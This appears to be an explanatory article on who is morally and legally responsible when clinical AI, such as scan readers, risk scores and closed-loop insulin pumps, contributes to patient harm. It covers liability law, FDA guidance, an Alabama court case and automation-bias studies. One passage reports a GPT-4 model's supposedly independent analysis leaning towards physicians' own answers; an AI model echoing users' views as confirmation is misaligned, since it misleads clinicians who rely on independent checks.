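# Clinical responsibility for AI-generated outputs in decision support and closed-loop systems

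## Decision support and the senses of responsibility

Clinical responsibility for AI-generated outputs concerns who answers, morally and legally, when software contributes to a patient's care. Hospitals use such software to read scans, estimate which patients are getting worse and set doses. Usually, the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision and answers for it. That arrangement applies less obviously to an insulin pump that changes its own dose every few minutes, or to a brain implant that turns a paralysed person's attempts to speak into words.

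Suppose a 60-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes goes into hospital for an operation. Before surgery she has a chest CT scan, and detection software marks a spot on one lung for the radiologist to review. On the ward, a second program calculates a risk score every hour from her oxygen level and heart rate, and alerts a nurse if the score rises. Throughout her stay she wears the insulin pump she uses at home. A sensor under her skin measures her glucose, and the pump adjusts her insulin dose without anyone approving the change.

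The patient is invented, but equipment like hers exists. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) covers insulin pumps and automated insulin delivery for adults in hospital. In a 2026 trial, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, nurses fitted pumps and glucose sensors to surgical patients. If the scan software misses a tumour, the alert never comes, or the pump gives too much insulin, who answers for it?

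### Outputs and loops

An output is any single result from a model, such as a mark on a scan, one hour's risk score or a change of dose. A missing result can matter as much as a wrong one, so Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count a system's failure to produce an output as an occurrence in its own right. They also mark a machine's "decisions", "actions" and "omissions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from a person's.

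Decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. The scan reader and the risk score fit this definition, but the insulin pump does not, because it leaves the clinician no decision to make about each dose. Usage varies, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, cites a description that covers reminders, order sets and documentation templates as well as diagnostic aids. The word "support" also doesn't specify how much the software influences a decision. According to *Diffused responsibility*, an article whose main example is software for tumour boards (the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment), even a ranking of diagnoses or treatments can influence what physicians and patients decide.

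The systems also differ in how often they produce outputs. The scan gets one reading, while the risk score is updated 24 times a day. The review *Closed-loop therapy* describes insulin systems that adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, or 144 to 288 times a day. A continuous output is a series of results produced at short intervals without a separate request for each. The pump's doses clearly fit this definition, and the hourly score is a slower example.

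The FDA similarly distinguishes a single measurement from what it calls a pattern. It treats one laboratory glucose result as a piece of medical information and the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also considers hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate visits. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples instead of a cut-off.

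In an open loop, the system's output goes to a person, and the patient's treatment does not change until that person acts. In a closed loop, the system's outputs change the patient's state, which the system then measures to set its next outputs. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the drug or energy. In the patient's case, the sensor measures glucose, the algorithm compares the reading with a target and sets a dose, and the pump delivers it. Her glucose changes in response, and the cycle repeats with the next reading.

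Glucose readings can feed either an open-loop or a closed-loop system. The FDA's examples include software that analyses a monitor's readings every 30 minutes and notifies a clinician of a possible low, and a program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for the patient. Both are open-loop because they leave the action to a person. The loop is closed when the readings go straight to an algorithm that drives a pump. The hourly risk score is continuous but still open-loop, because even if giving oxygen may well lower the next score, the nurse is the one who gives it.

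Even closed-loop insulin pumps depend on their users. The approved systems in *Closed-loop therapy* are all "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to enter meals. The user may also set the glucose target. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* describes one such system, CamAPS FX, which adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes towards a default of 105 mg/dL. Users can choose any target from 80 to 198 mg/dL and vary it through the day in segments as short as half an hour.

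### Five senses of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for a harm?" can mean several things, so people who seem to disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions. Much of the literature starts from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter and colleagues take four senses of responsibility from him (causal, role, moral and legal liability), while Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six. For clinical cases, it helps to add a fifth sense to Hart's four: accountability, meaning having to explain what happened.

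Suppose that on the evening after her operation the patient enters her supper into the pump, which delivers the mealtime insulin. She then feels sick and leaves the food. The pump can reduce further delivery but cannot remove the insulin it has already given. Her phone sounds an alarm in a bedside drawer, where nobody hears it. The night nurse misses the fingerprick glucose test that the ward's plan schedules for two in the morning because she is resuscitating someone else. A manager had left the nurse alone on the ward after several warnings that this was unsafe. At three the patient has a seizure and falls.

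| Sense | The question | Who or what, in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought the harm about? | The meal entry, the pump's dose and the missed test, among other things |
| Role | Whose job was it? | The night nurse's: the two o'clock test was her task |
| Moral | Who deserves blame or credit? | The manager, who knew that the staffing was unsafe |
| Legal liability | Who pays? | The hospital, because the manager works for it |
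| Accountability | Who must explain? | The consultant in charge, who has to tell the patient what went wrong |

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The seizure followed from the mealtime insulin, the uneaten food and the absence of any check. No two of these would have been enough without the third, so each is a cause. The test does not identify a main cause, and it applies equally to machines and people. Meeting it does not imply blame. For example, the patient helped cause her own seizure by entering a meal she fully expected to eat.

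Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. It exists before anything goes wrong, and an institution can assign it badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The nurse's task was clear and sensible, but with a resuscitation under way and no colleague on the ward, she could not do it without abandoning a more urgent one.

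Many philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility, which *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, traces to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness or staying ignorant through negligence is no excuse. Porter and colleagues add that blame requires a failure to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care and respect for others. The nurse knew about the test but had no practical way to do it, whereas the manager had both the warnings and the power to act on them. With complex software it can be hard to find anyone who meets the conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

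"Accountability" is the least consistently used of the five words. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses moral accountability and moral responsibility interchangeably. Porter and colleagues reserve "moral accountability" for cases where someone deserves blame. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a survey of the literature, finds that "responsibility" can stand in for either "accountability" or "liability". It also reports a useful distinction, that an accountable person has to give an account, while liability adds the possibility of a sanction. On that narrow reading, the consultant owes the patient an explanation even if the consultant did nothing wrong.

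These senses of responsibility are distinct, but some depend on others. According to Porter and colleagues, causation is necessary for both moral responsibility and liability. Liability also requires a legal duty, and neither causation nor a legal duty is sufficient by itself. In Vincent's scheme, as summarized on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), judgments about responsibility for an outcome follow from judgments about causes and roles. A disagreement over whether the hospital should pay may therefore stem from a disagreement over whose job the two o'clock test was.

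Moral and legal responsibility can also exist without each other. If the glucose sensor had left the factory with a defect that no reasonable check would have caught, its maker might have to pay damages even though nobody deserved blame. A nurse who slept through an alarm might deserve blame even if the patient came to no harm, but a court would then have no injury to compensate.

### The parties

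Duties, blame and compensation are matters for people and institutions, not the software. The software can be a cause, and engineers can give it tasks, but Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also argue that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act differently.

The patient usually suffers the harm, but a patient who wears a pump is also its user. The FDA advises makers of closed-loop devices to establish whether physicians, nurses, patients or other caregivers will operate them, and gives the example of a patient who can change the target level. A setting she chose may then contribute to any harm she suffers.

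The clinicians in this case are the radiologist, the nurse and the consultant. In advice last reviewed in April 2023, Health Education England, then the training body of the English health service, distinguished an algorithm's prediction from the decision a clinician makes with it. On this view, a clinician who cannot fully understand how a "black-box" algorithm reached its prediction cannot reasonably answer for the prediction, but may still have to answer for the decision.

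The clinicians work in a hospital that chooses the software, sets the staffing and writes the ward's procedures. Although the hospital is an institution, the law treats it as a person that can owe duties and pay damages.

The "developer" of a system is often several companies. In the surgical trial of automated insulin delivery, Medtronic made the pump, SiBionics the glucose sensor and Redmi or Huawei the phone, and the control algorithm was open-source. *Closed-loop therapy* also mentions "do it yourself" systems that no regulator has approved. What developers owe to patients is disputed. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that they should accept a duty of care like the clinician's, because they build their systems to influence treatment. This is an ethical claim and doesn't settle whether a court would find the same duty in law.

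A regulator such as the FDA decides which devices may go on sale and what evidence their makers must supply. It has mainly role responsibility, although Health Education England includes those who validated or approved a tool among the people who could be responsible for it. An insurer is the least involved in the patient's care. It pays because it has a contract to cover someone else's liability, so it may bear the whole cost of an injury it did nothing to cause. NHS Resolution, a public body, runs schemes that do a similar job for NHS hospitals in England.

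Clinicians notice when the law leaves this division unclear. A consultant psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable, as "the clinician of record", for following bad AI advice. The psychiatrist found no answer in Jordanian law on whether the hospital or the software company would also be liable.

### Negligence, employer's liability and product liability

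An injured patient can usually seek compensation under three bodies of law. The outline below follows the common law, which is used in England, the United States, India and many other countries, though other legal systems have comparable rules.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. According to Porter and colleagues, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty. The defendant's conduct is compared with that of a reasonable person doing the same job. If the radiologist dismisses the software's mark and the spot proves to be cancer, the radiologist clearly owed the patient a duty. Whether there was a breach depends on how a reasonable radiologist would have read the same image. Even if there was a breach, the claim may fail on causation, for instance if earlier treatment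 would have made no difference.

Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for wrongs committed by its staff, lets the patient claim from the hospital even if the hospital itself made no mistake. The patient still has to prove that an employee committed a wrong, because vicarious liability attributes that wrong to the hospital and is not a separate wrong. The hospital pays for the manager's staffing decision on this basis.

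Product liability is strict, so the producer of a defective product pays for the injury the defect causes even if it took every reasonable care. If a manufacturing fault had made the patient's sensor read too high, her lawyers would try to prove the fault and its link to the seizure, but would not need to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. They might also sue for negligence, since a defective product sometimes supports both claims.

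It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to clinical AI, and Health Education England found no established case law in 2023. It thought courts might treat a decision-making tool like any other clinical tool and focus on the clinician's negligence. But it could not tell how the existing frameworks would apply to software that makes a clinical decision with no clinician involved, such as a program that triages referrals.

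## The model in which AI advises and the clinician decides

The usual arrangement for clinical software, in which the clinician decides and answers for the decision, is the advisory model. As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. The output is only advice, so nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts.
2. The clinician can judge the advice on independent grounds.
3. The clinician is free to reject it.
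4. The decision is therefore the clinician's, and so is responsibility for it.

Independent grounds are evidence other than the output. The radiologist in the earlier case can look at the spot the software marked and compare it with the rest of the scan. The nurse who gets a high risk score can examine the patient. A clinician who accepts a score only because the software is usually right may be acting sensibly, but hasn't judged that particular score.

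The argument fits the two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, understanding and control. Clinicians have understanding if they can judge the advice, and control if they can reject it. A clinician who lacks these may still formally make the decision, by signing a report or clicking "accept", but blaming that clinician for the result is much harder to justify.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the clinician is responsible for the decision, and others may be responsible too. A company that sells faulty software may be to blame for the fault even if a careful clinician would have caught it, since two parties can both be to blame for one harm. The conclusion that *only* the clinician is responsible also requires the assumption that the developer owes the patient nothing when a clinician makes the final decision.

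### Origins in the 1980s

People were debating this arrangement before much relevant software existed. Research on computer-aided diagnosis began in the 1960s, but according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, few if any programs were yet acting as consultants to physicians. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel had already asked in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985) when it is appropriate to use a medical program, who should use it, and what legal status it has if it gives medical advice.

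A program's legal status mattered because it resembled both a product, which would be subject to strict liability, and a service, which would usually be subject to negligence claims. Later legal writing predicted that courts would mostly apply the ordinary negligence rules of medical malpractice and use strict liability only in special circumstances. Under malpractice rules, the clinician would remain central because a claim depends on what a reasonable clinician would have done.

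Miller later gave a firmer answer with Goodman and Cushman. In *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics* (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014), they set out as a guiding principle that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision, and added that its users should be clinically qualified. Their reason was that specially trained people remain, "so far", best able to care for other people. That argument would weaken if software came to outperform clinicians at a task. The case for having a person who is accountable to the patient doesn't depend on whether people or software perform better.

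Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) warned in *Computers in medicine* that physicians might be liable for failing to use an information system, even an uncommon one, if it was accessible and reduced the risk to the patient. On this view, doctors may be free to reject a program's advice but still have to consult it. A doctor who rejects advice that later proves right may also have to explain why, so doctors in the advisory model need a reason to reject advice.

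### The US test for exempt software

In the United States, whether decision-support software is legally a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't have to meet the device rules, which can include obtaining FDA clearance or approval before sale. To be excluded, software must meet all four requirements below. The examples come from the FDA guidance of 29 January 2026, which explains how the agency interprets the statute but is not legally binding.

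| Requirement | An example that meets it | An example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse a medical image, signal or pattern | Software that uses a radiologist's written report | Software that analyses the CT scan itself |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Software that uses a blood pressure result | Software that uses a file of genetic variants from a sequencer |
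| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of glaucoma treatments for a doctor | An insulin-dose calculator for a patient |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | A ranked list of cancer drugs with the full study reports | A ranked list of depression treatments without them |

The requirement of independent review comes closest to the argument that AI advises and the clinician decides. The maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. With each output, the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag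 any missing or unexpected data. The agency expects this even when the software is complex or proprietary.

One of the FDA's examples of a failure is a program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarizes its performance. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the clinician can't tell which information the software took from the record, whether the maker validated it on data independent of the training set, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

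Yet a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation without being able to judge whether it is right. A doctor might read a good account of how a company built and tested a risk model and still be unable to tell whether this patient's risk is 8% or 16%. Conversely, a radiologist may know very little about how detection software works but can see whether the spot it marked is just a blood vessel. The advisory argument depends on the clinician's ability to judge the output, which good documentation alone does not guarantee.

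The FDA regulates software that analyses images, signals or patterns, however easily a clinician could check the result. It considers five consecutive intervals between heartbeats enough to form a pattern, so it regulates software that analyses them even if the software only suggests follow-up tests. But it says a program that uses the average daily step count of a patient with lung disease may be exempt. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the 2026 wording on patterns as more a clarification than a real change.

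The software that marks the spot on the patient's lung scan is a device because it analyses an image. A second program that listed follow-up options based on the radiologist's written description of the same spot could be exempt, even though the mark on the image is arguably easier for a radiologist to check.

A clinician can choose from a list of options but can only accept or refuse a single recommendation. The FDA accordingly allows lists, including ranked ones, but treats software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive as a device. It does not intend to enforce the device rules, however, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. As the National Law Review points out, the agency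 has not explained how it will judge that only one option is appropriate.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the exception for single recommendations, but it remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are also devices, as is the hourly risk score on the patient's ward.

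*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA used to treat urgency as a reason why software was not really giving a recommendation. Since January 2026 the agency has treated it mainly as an obstacle to independent review. This fits the reason for the limit better, although Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

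The test concerns what the maker intends and provides, so software can pass even if busy clinicians never open the study reports. Passing does not settle who pays for an injury. The radiologist makes the final decision about the scan whether or not the software is a device. The exemption matters because, if the FDA has not reviewed a program before sale, more depends on the maker's own testing and the clinician's judgment.

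### The learned intermediary and the Alabama case

American product-liability law also relies on the clinician's judgment. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about a product's dangers, but under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet this duty by adequately warning the prescribing clinician instead of the patient. The clinician knows the patient's history, can weigh the risk against the benefit, and decides what the patient needs to be told.

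Suppose the lung software often misses spots close to the diaphragm, and its maker knows this. If the maker clearly warns radiologists, it can argue that it had no separate duty to warn each patient. If it says nothing, the doctrine doesn't protect it, because the radiologist had no warning to act on. The doctrine covers only warnings, so it is no defence to a claim that a manufacturing fault made the product dangerous. It is also less certain to apply to decision support than to drugs, partly because courts may not treat all software as a product.

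*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a wrongful-death suit over a heart-screening program, raised a similar question about the developer's duty. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled in May 2023 without mentioning the learned-intermediary doctrine. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

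The clinic, owned by two family doctors, licensed its screening program from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into its software. The software classified each result as "normal" or "abnormal" and produced a report for the doctor and the patient. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. HeartWise said its program was like an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors interpret with their own expertise.

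Sampson's report classified his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the doctors had read his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and also found it normal. That doctor reviewed the ultrasound report but testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson's death. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect at a follow-up visit in September that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

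His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. She claimed that their negligence had caused her husband's death, and that HeartWise and the clinic had misled him about what the screening could do. A lower court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court partly disagreed:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | HeartWise won |
| Fraud by HeartWise | The claim could continue |
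| Fraud by the clinic | The clinic won |
| Negligence by the doctors and the clinic | The claim could continue |

In deciding whether HeartWise was negligent, the court relied partly on the licence, which gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors were responsible for reading scans, diagnosing heart conditions and deciding on referrals, the tasks that Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of performing badly. None of the nine justices dissented from this part of the ruling.

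The licence was only one of the court's reasons. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and said HeartWise would have been responsible for entering the data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols. Alicia Sampson had alleged neither, and her complaint did not allege that HeartWise designed the program negligently. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise. He thought the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. The court also found that her allegations concerned medical care. Such allegations came under an Alabama malpractice statute, which she agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

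Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors. That fairly describes part of the negligence ruling but omits the fraud claim. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and there was evidence that Sampson had looked at the company's website before his visit. The court let the fraud claim continue because it found enough evidence that he had relied on the company's statements. One justice dissented on this point. The court did not decide whether the statements were false or had caused his death.

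The Supreme Court also did not decide whether the doctors were careless. They had never asked the lower court to dismiss the negligence claim against them, so the Supreme Court sent it back without ruling on it. The case therefore offers limited support for the advisory model. A developer can cite a contract that leaves decisions to clinicians, at least when the complaint is about those decisions. The ruling helps the developer much less against a patient who can show that the software was inaccurate or that the company's advertising misled him. The software may not have been AI in the modern sense, since the opinion describes a program that applied a university researcher's screening protocols.

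### The case for the model

*Sampson* also illustrates why it makes sense to put a clinician in charge. Someone at the clinic could have considered Sampson's age and his father's death together and asked whether these were the right tests. According to the cardiology expert, nothing in the HeartWise program could have diagnosed him. A clinician can notice that a patient falls outside the group a program was built for, or has a question the program cannot answer.

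The model also gives the patient somebody to ask. If the radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to be cancer, the patient knows whose report to question, and the radiologist can describe what the spot looked like and why it seemed harmless. A licensing body can investigate the radiologist, require more training or end the radiologist's career, none of which it can do to the software. The radiologist knows this in advance and so has a personal reason to check the mark properly.

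Hospitals and software companies are also identifiable and usually have more money, which is a good reason to make them share the cost of an injury. It is a weaker reason to remove the clinician's responsibility, because neither the company nor the hospital's managers looked at the patient's scan and decided what to do. Responsibility also gives clinicians an incentive to check the AI's output, but this works only if they are able to check it. If they aren't, the threat of discipline makes their job more frightening without making the patient safer.

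Professional bodies have generally defended the clinician's authority. The American Medical Association has adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. It calls for physician oversight wherever AI is used in patient care, and for decision-support tools that physicians can understand and evaluate. It also opposes insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when deciding what to cover.

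What is called oversight can involve very little review. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a November 2024 policy report, cites ProPublica's reporting on tools that the insurer Cigna used to process claims. Cigna reportedly denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review for each. These were insurance decisions, but a clinician with the same amount of time could not independently judge a diagnosis either.

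Physicians may want authority over decisions without wanting all the liability. The psychiatrist interviewed in Jordan expected to be liable, but may not have wanted to be. The AMA more clearly wants physicians to keep the final decision without being liable for every software error. The same AMA report lists liability for AI that performs poorly among physicians' most significant concerns, and records the association's strong opposition to a federal rule that created new liability for physicians whose algorithms discriminate. In November 2026, as Bettelheim reported, the AMA sought legal protection for physicians who use AI products as intended.

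### A scan the radiologist can check

Having AI advise and the clinician decide works well for the mark on the patient's lung scan. The software has marked one spot on an image that the radiologist can see. The radiologist trained to read such images without software and may have an earlier scan for comparison. The operation is planned, so there is time to look again or ask a colleague. Nobody will treat the spot as cancer because of the mark alone.

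Suppose the radiologist decides that the spot is a harmless scar that hasn't changed since an earlier scan. This is the radiologist's own judgment, and the reasons for it would make sense to a colleague who had never seen the software's mark. If the judgment proves wrong, it's fair to ask the radiologist to explain it, even if the mistake wasn't negligent.

The hospital has to make this possible by allowing enough time for the reading and letting the radiologist dismiss a mark without a penalty or an elaborate justification. The radiologist also needs to know what the software looks for. In *Sampson*, the ultrasound screening covered only the heart's main pumping chamber, and one of the family's experts doubted that patients would realise how limited it was. Lung-nodule software may similarly be no help in finding a broken rib.

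A scan that the software leaves unmarked is harder to check than one it marks. A mark directs the radiologist to a particular spot, but confirming that the software hasn't missed anything requires reading the whole scan, which takes about as long as reading it without software. If a hospital shortens the time for each reading because the software has already analyzed the images, the radiologist may have time to check the marks but not to look for what the software missed.

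## What endorsing an output requires

A radiologist who has time to check only the areas the software marked still signs a report on the whole scan, and so endorses findings about parts they did not examine. Whether it is fair to hold a clinician responsible for an output depends on what they did, or could have done, before accepting it.

Endorsement is a competent person's acceptance of one output, after examining it on independent grounds and while still able to reject it. It has five conditions:

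| Condition | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The person considers this output for this patient | A doctor approves a page of results with one click |
| Competence | The person can tell a good output of this kind from a bad one | A surgeon accepts a scan reading that only a radiologist could assess |
| Independent grounds | The person has evidence that did not come from the model | A nurse sees only a risk score and the model's stated confidence in it |
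| Time | The person can finish the examination before the output takes effect | A pharmacist reviews a dose after the pump has delivered it |
| Power to reject | The person can refuse the output without an unreasonable cost | A manager disciplines staff who override the software |

A clinician can endorse an output that is wrong. A radiologist who examines a mark carefully and agrees that it looks like cancer has endorsed it, even if it turns out not to be cancer. Approving a correct mark without looking at it isn't endorsement.

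A lack of endorsement doesn't always excuse the clinician either. A radiologist who has the skill, the scan and plenty of time but doesn't look is careless, and it's fair to blame them.

A signature on a report records that a clinician accepted it, but not how long they spent on the scan, or whether they looked at it at all. Failing to object is even weaker evidence of endorsement. If a patient's hourly risk score stays low, no alert sounds and the nurse may never see the score, so the nurse's silence doesn't mean they agree with it.

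General trust in a tool, however reasonable, isn't endorsement either. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the software's errors.

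### Three ways of working

The conditions are easiest to meet when the clinician judges the case first. For example, the radiologist could read the patient's chest CT without the software, note an opinion and then turn on the software's marks. If the marks agree with that opinion, the radiologist already has reasons for it that don't depend on the model. If they disagree, the radiologist can re-examine the image more closely.

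Many clinicians expect to use AI as this kind of check. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 cardiologists about an algorithm for ruling out the disease. Eight saw a benefit in using it to clarify or verify the physician's own analysis.

A radiologist who reads the image first may still give way to the software when they disagree, without endorsing its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category (BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks), some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their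 confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The trainees who had overlooked something may well have endorsed the new reading, since they had a finding on the image to examine.

In a second experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs on their own before seeing the AI's feedback, and could then change their answers. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

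If the radiologist opens the scan with the marks already showing, the image still provides the same independent evidence. Endorsement is therefore still possible, but the radiologist has to examine the image with the software's answer in view. The temptation to rely on that answer is greater if the software has labelled the whole examination normal. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in Germany could see such labels in their worklists before opening the images. The viewer also had a tab that showed only the "normal" examinations, one after another, for faster reading. Some radiologists tended to read all of these together and then switch to other software for the rest.

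Seeing the AI first doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of the language model GPT-4 either before or after answering written cases themselves. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that consulted it second. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75% overall.

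However, the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, and a physician can score well by copying a good model without checking anything. High accuracy therefore can't show that clinicians endorsed the advice. In the trial, when physicians consulted the AI second, their answers were in the prompt, and the model's supposedly independent analysis appeared to lean towards them. The model's agreement may therefore have repeated a physician's opinion rather than independently confirmed it.

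In the third case, a doctor finishes a clinic with fifty patient messages to answer, and a language model has already drafted a reply to each. The doctor glances at each draft and presses send. The doctor is competent to judge the advice and can delete any draft, and the patients' records would provide independent grounds for judging it. But a reply about a painkiller may read well and still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, and the doctor may discover the problem only by opening the record. If the doctor opens three records and doesn't know the other patients, the doctor has endorsed perhaps three of the fifty replies, despite signing them all.

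Mass General Brigham, a US hospital system, reported in 2024 that 58% of GPT-4's draft replies were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. At that rate, three or four of the fifty drafts would be unsafe. Current models may do better, but the doctor would still have to find any wrong drafts among many that were fine.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Researchers can make some advice wrong to test whether clinicians check it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7%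 to 19.8%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

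Three assessors, who didn't know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

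The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from correct advice helping the control group rather than from wrong advice doing harm. A physician who misses a diagnosis after reading wrong advice might have missed it without any advice.

Other studies do compare readers with and without the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The groups were small, but the inexperienced readers had enough evidence to judge many of these scans correctly without the AI.

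Some clinicians check AI more closely than they check each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling the second readers who or what had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

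Even these attentive readers were better at dismissing false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Across human and AI first readings, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. As with the unmarked lung scan, they had to search the rest of the image to find what had been missed.

Specialists may also catch errors in written advice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. Clinicians overseeing the model identified hallucinations most of the time, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with its help. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations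 the cardiologists missed. Still, the trial is evidence that clinicians don't simply accept whatever a fluent model writes.

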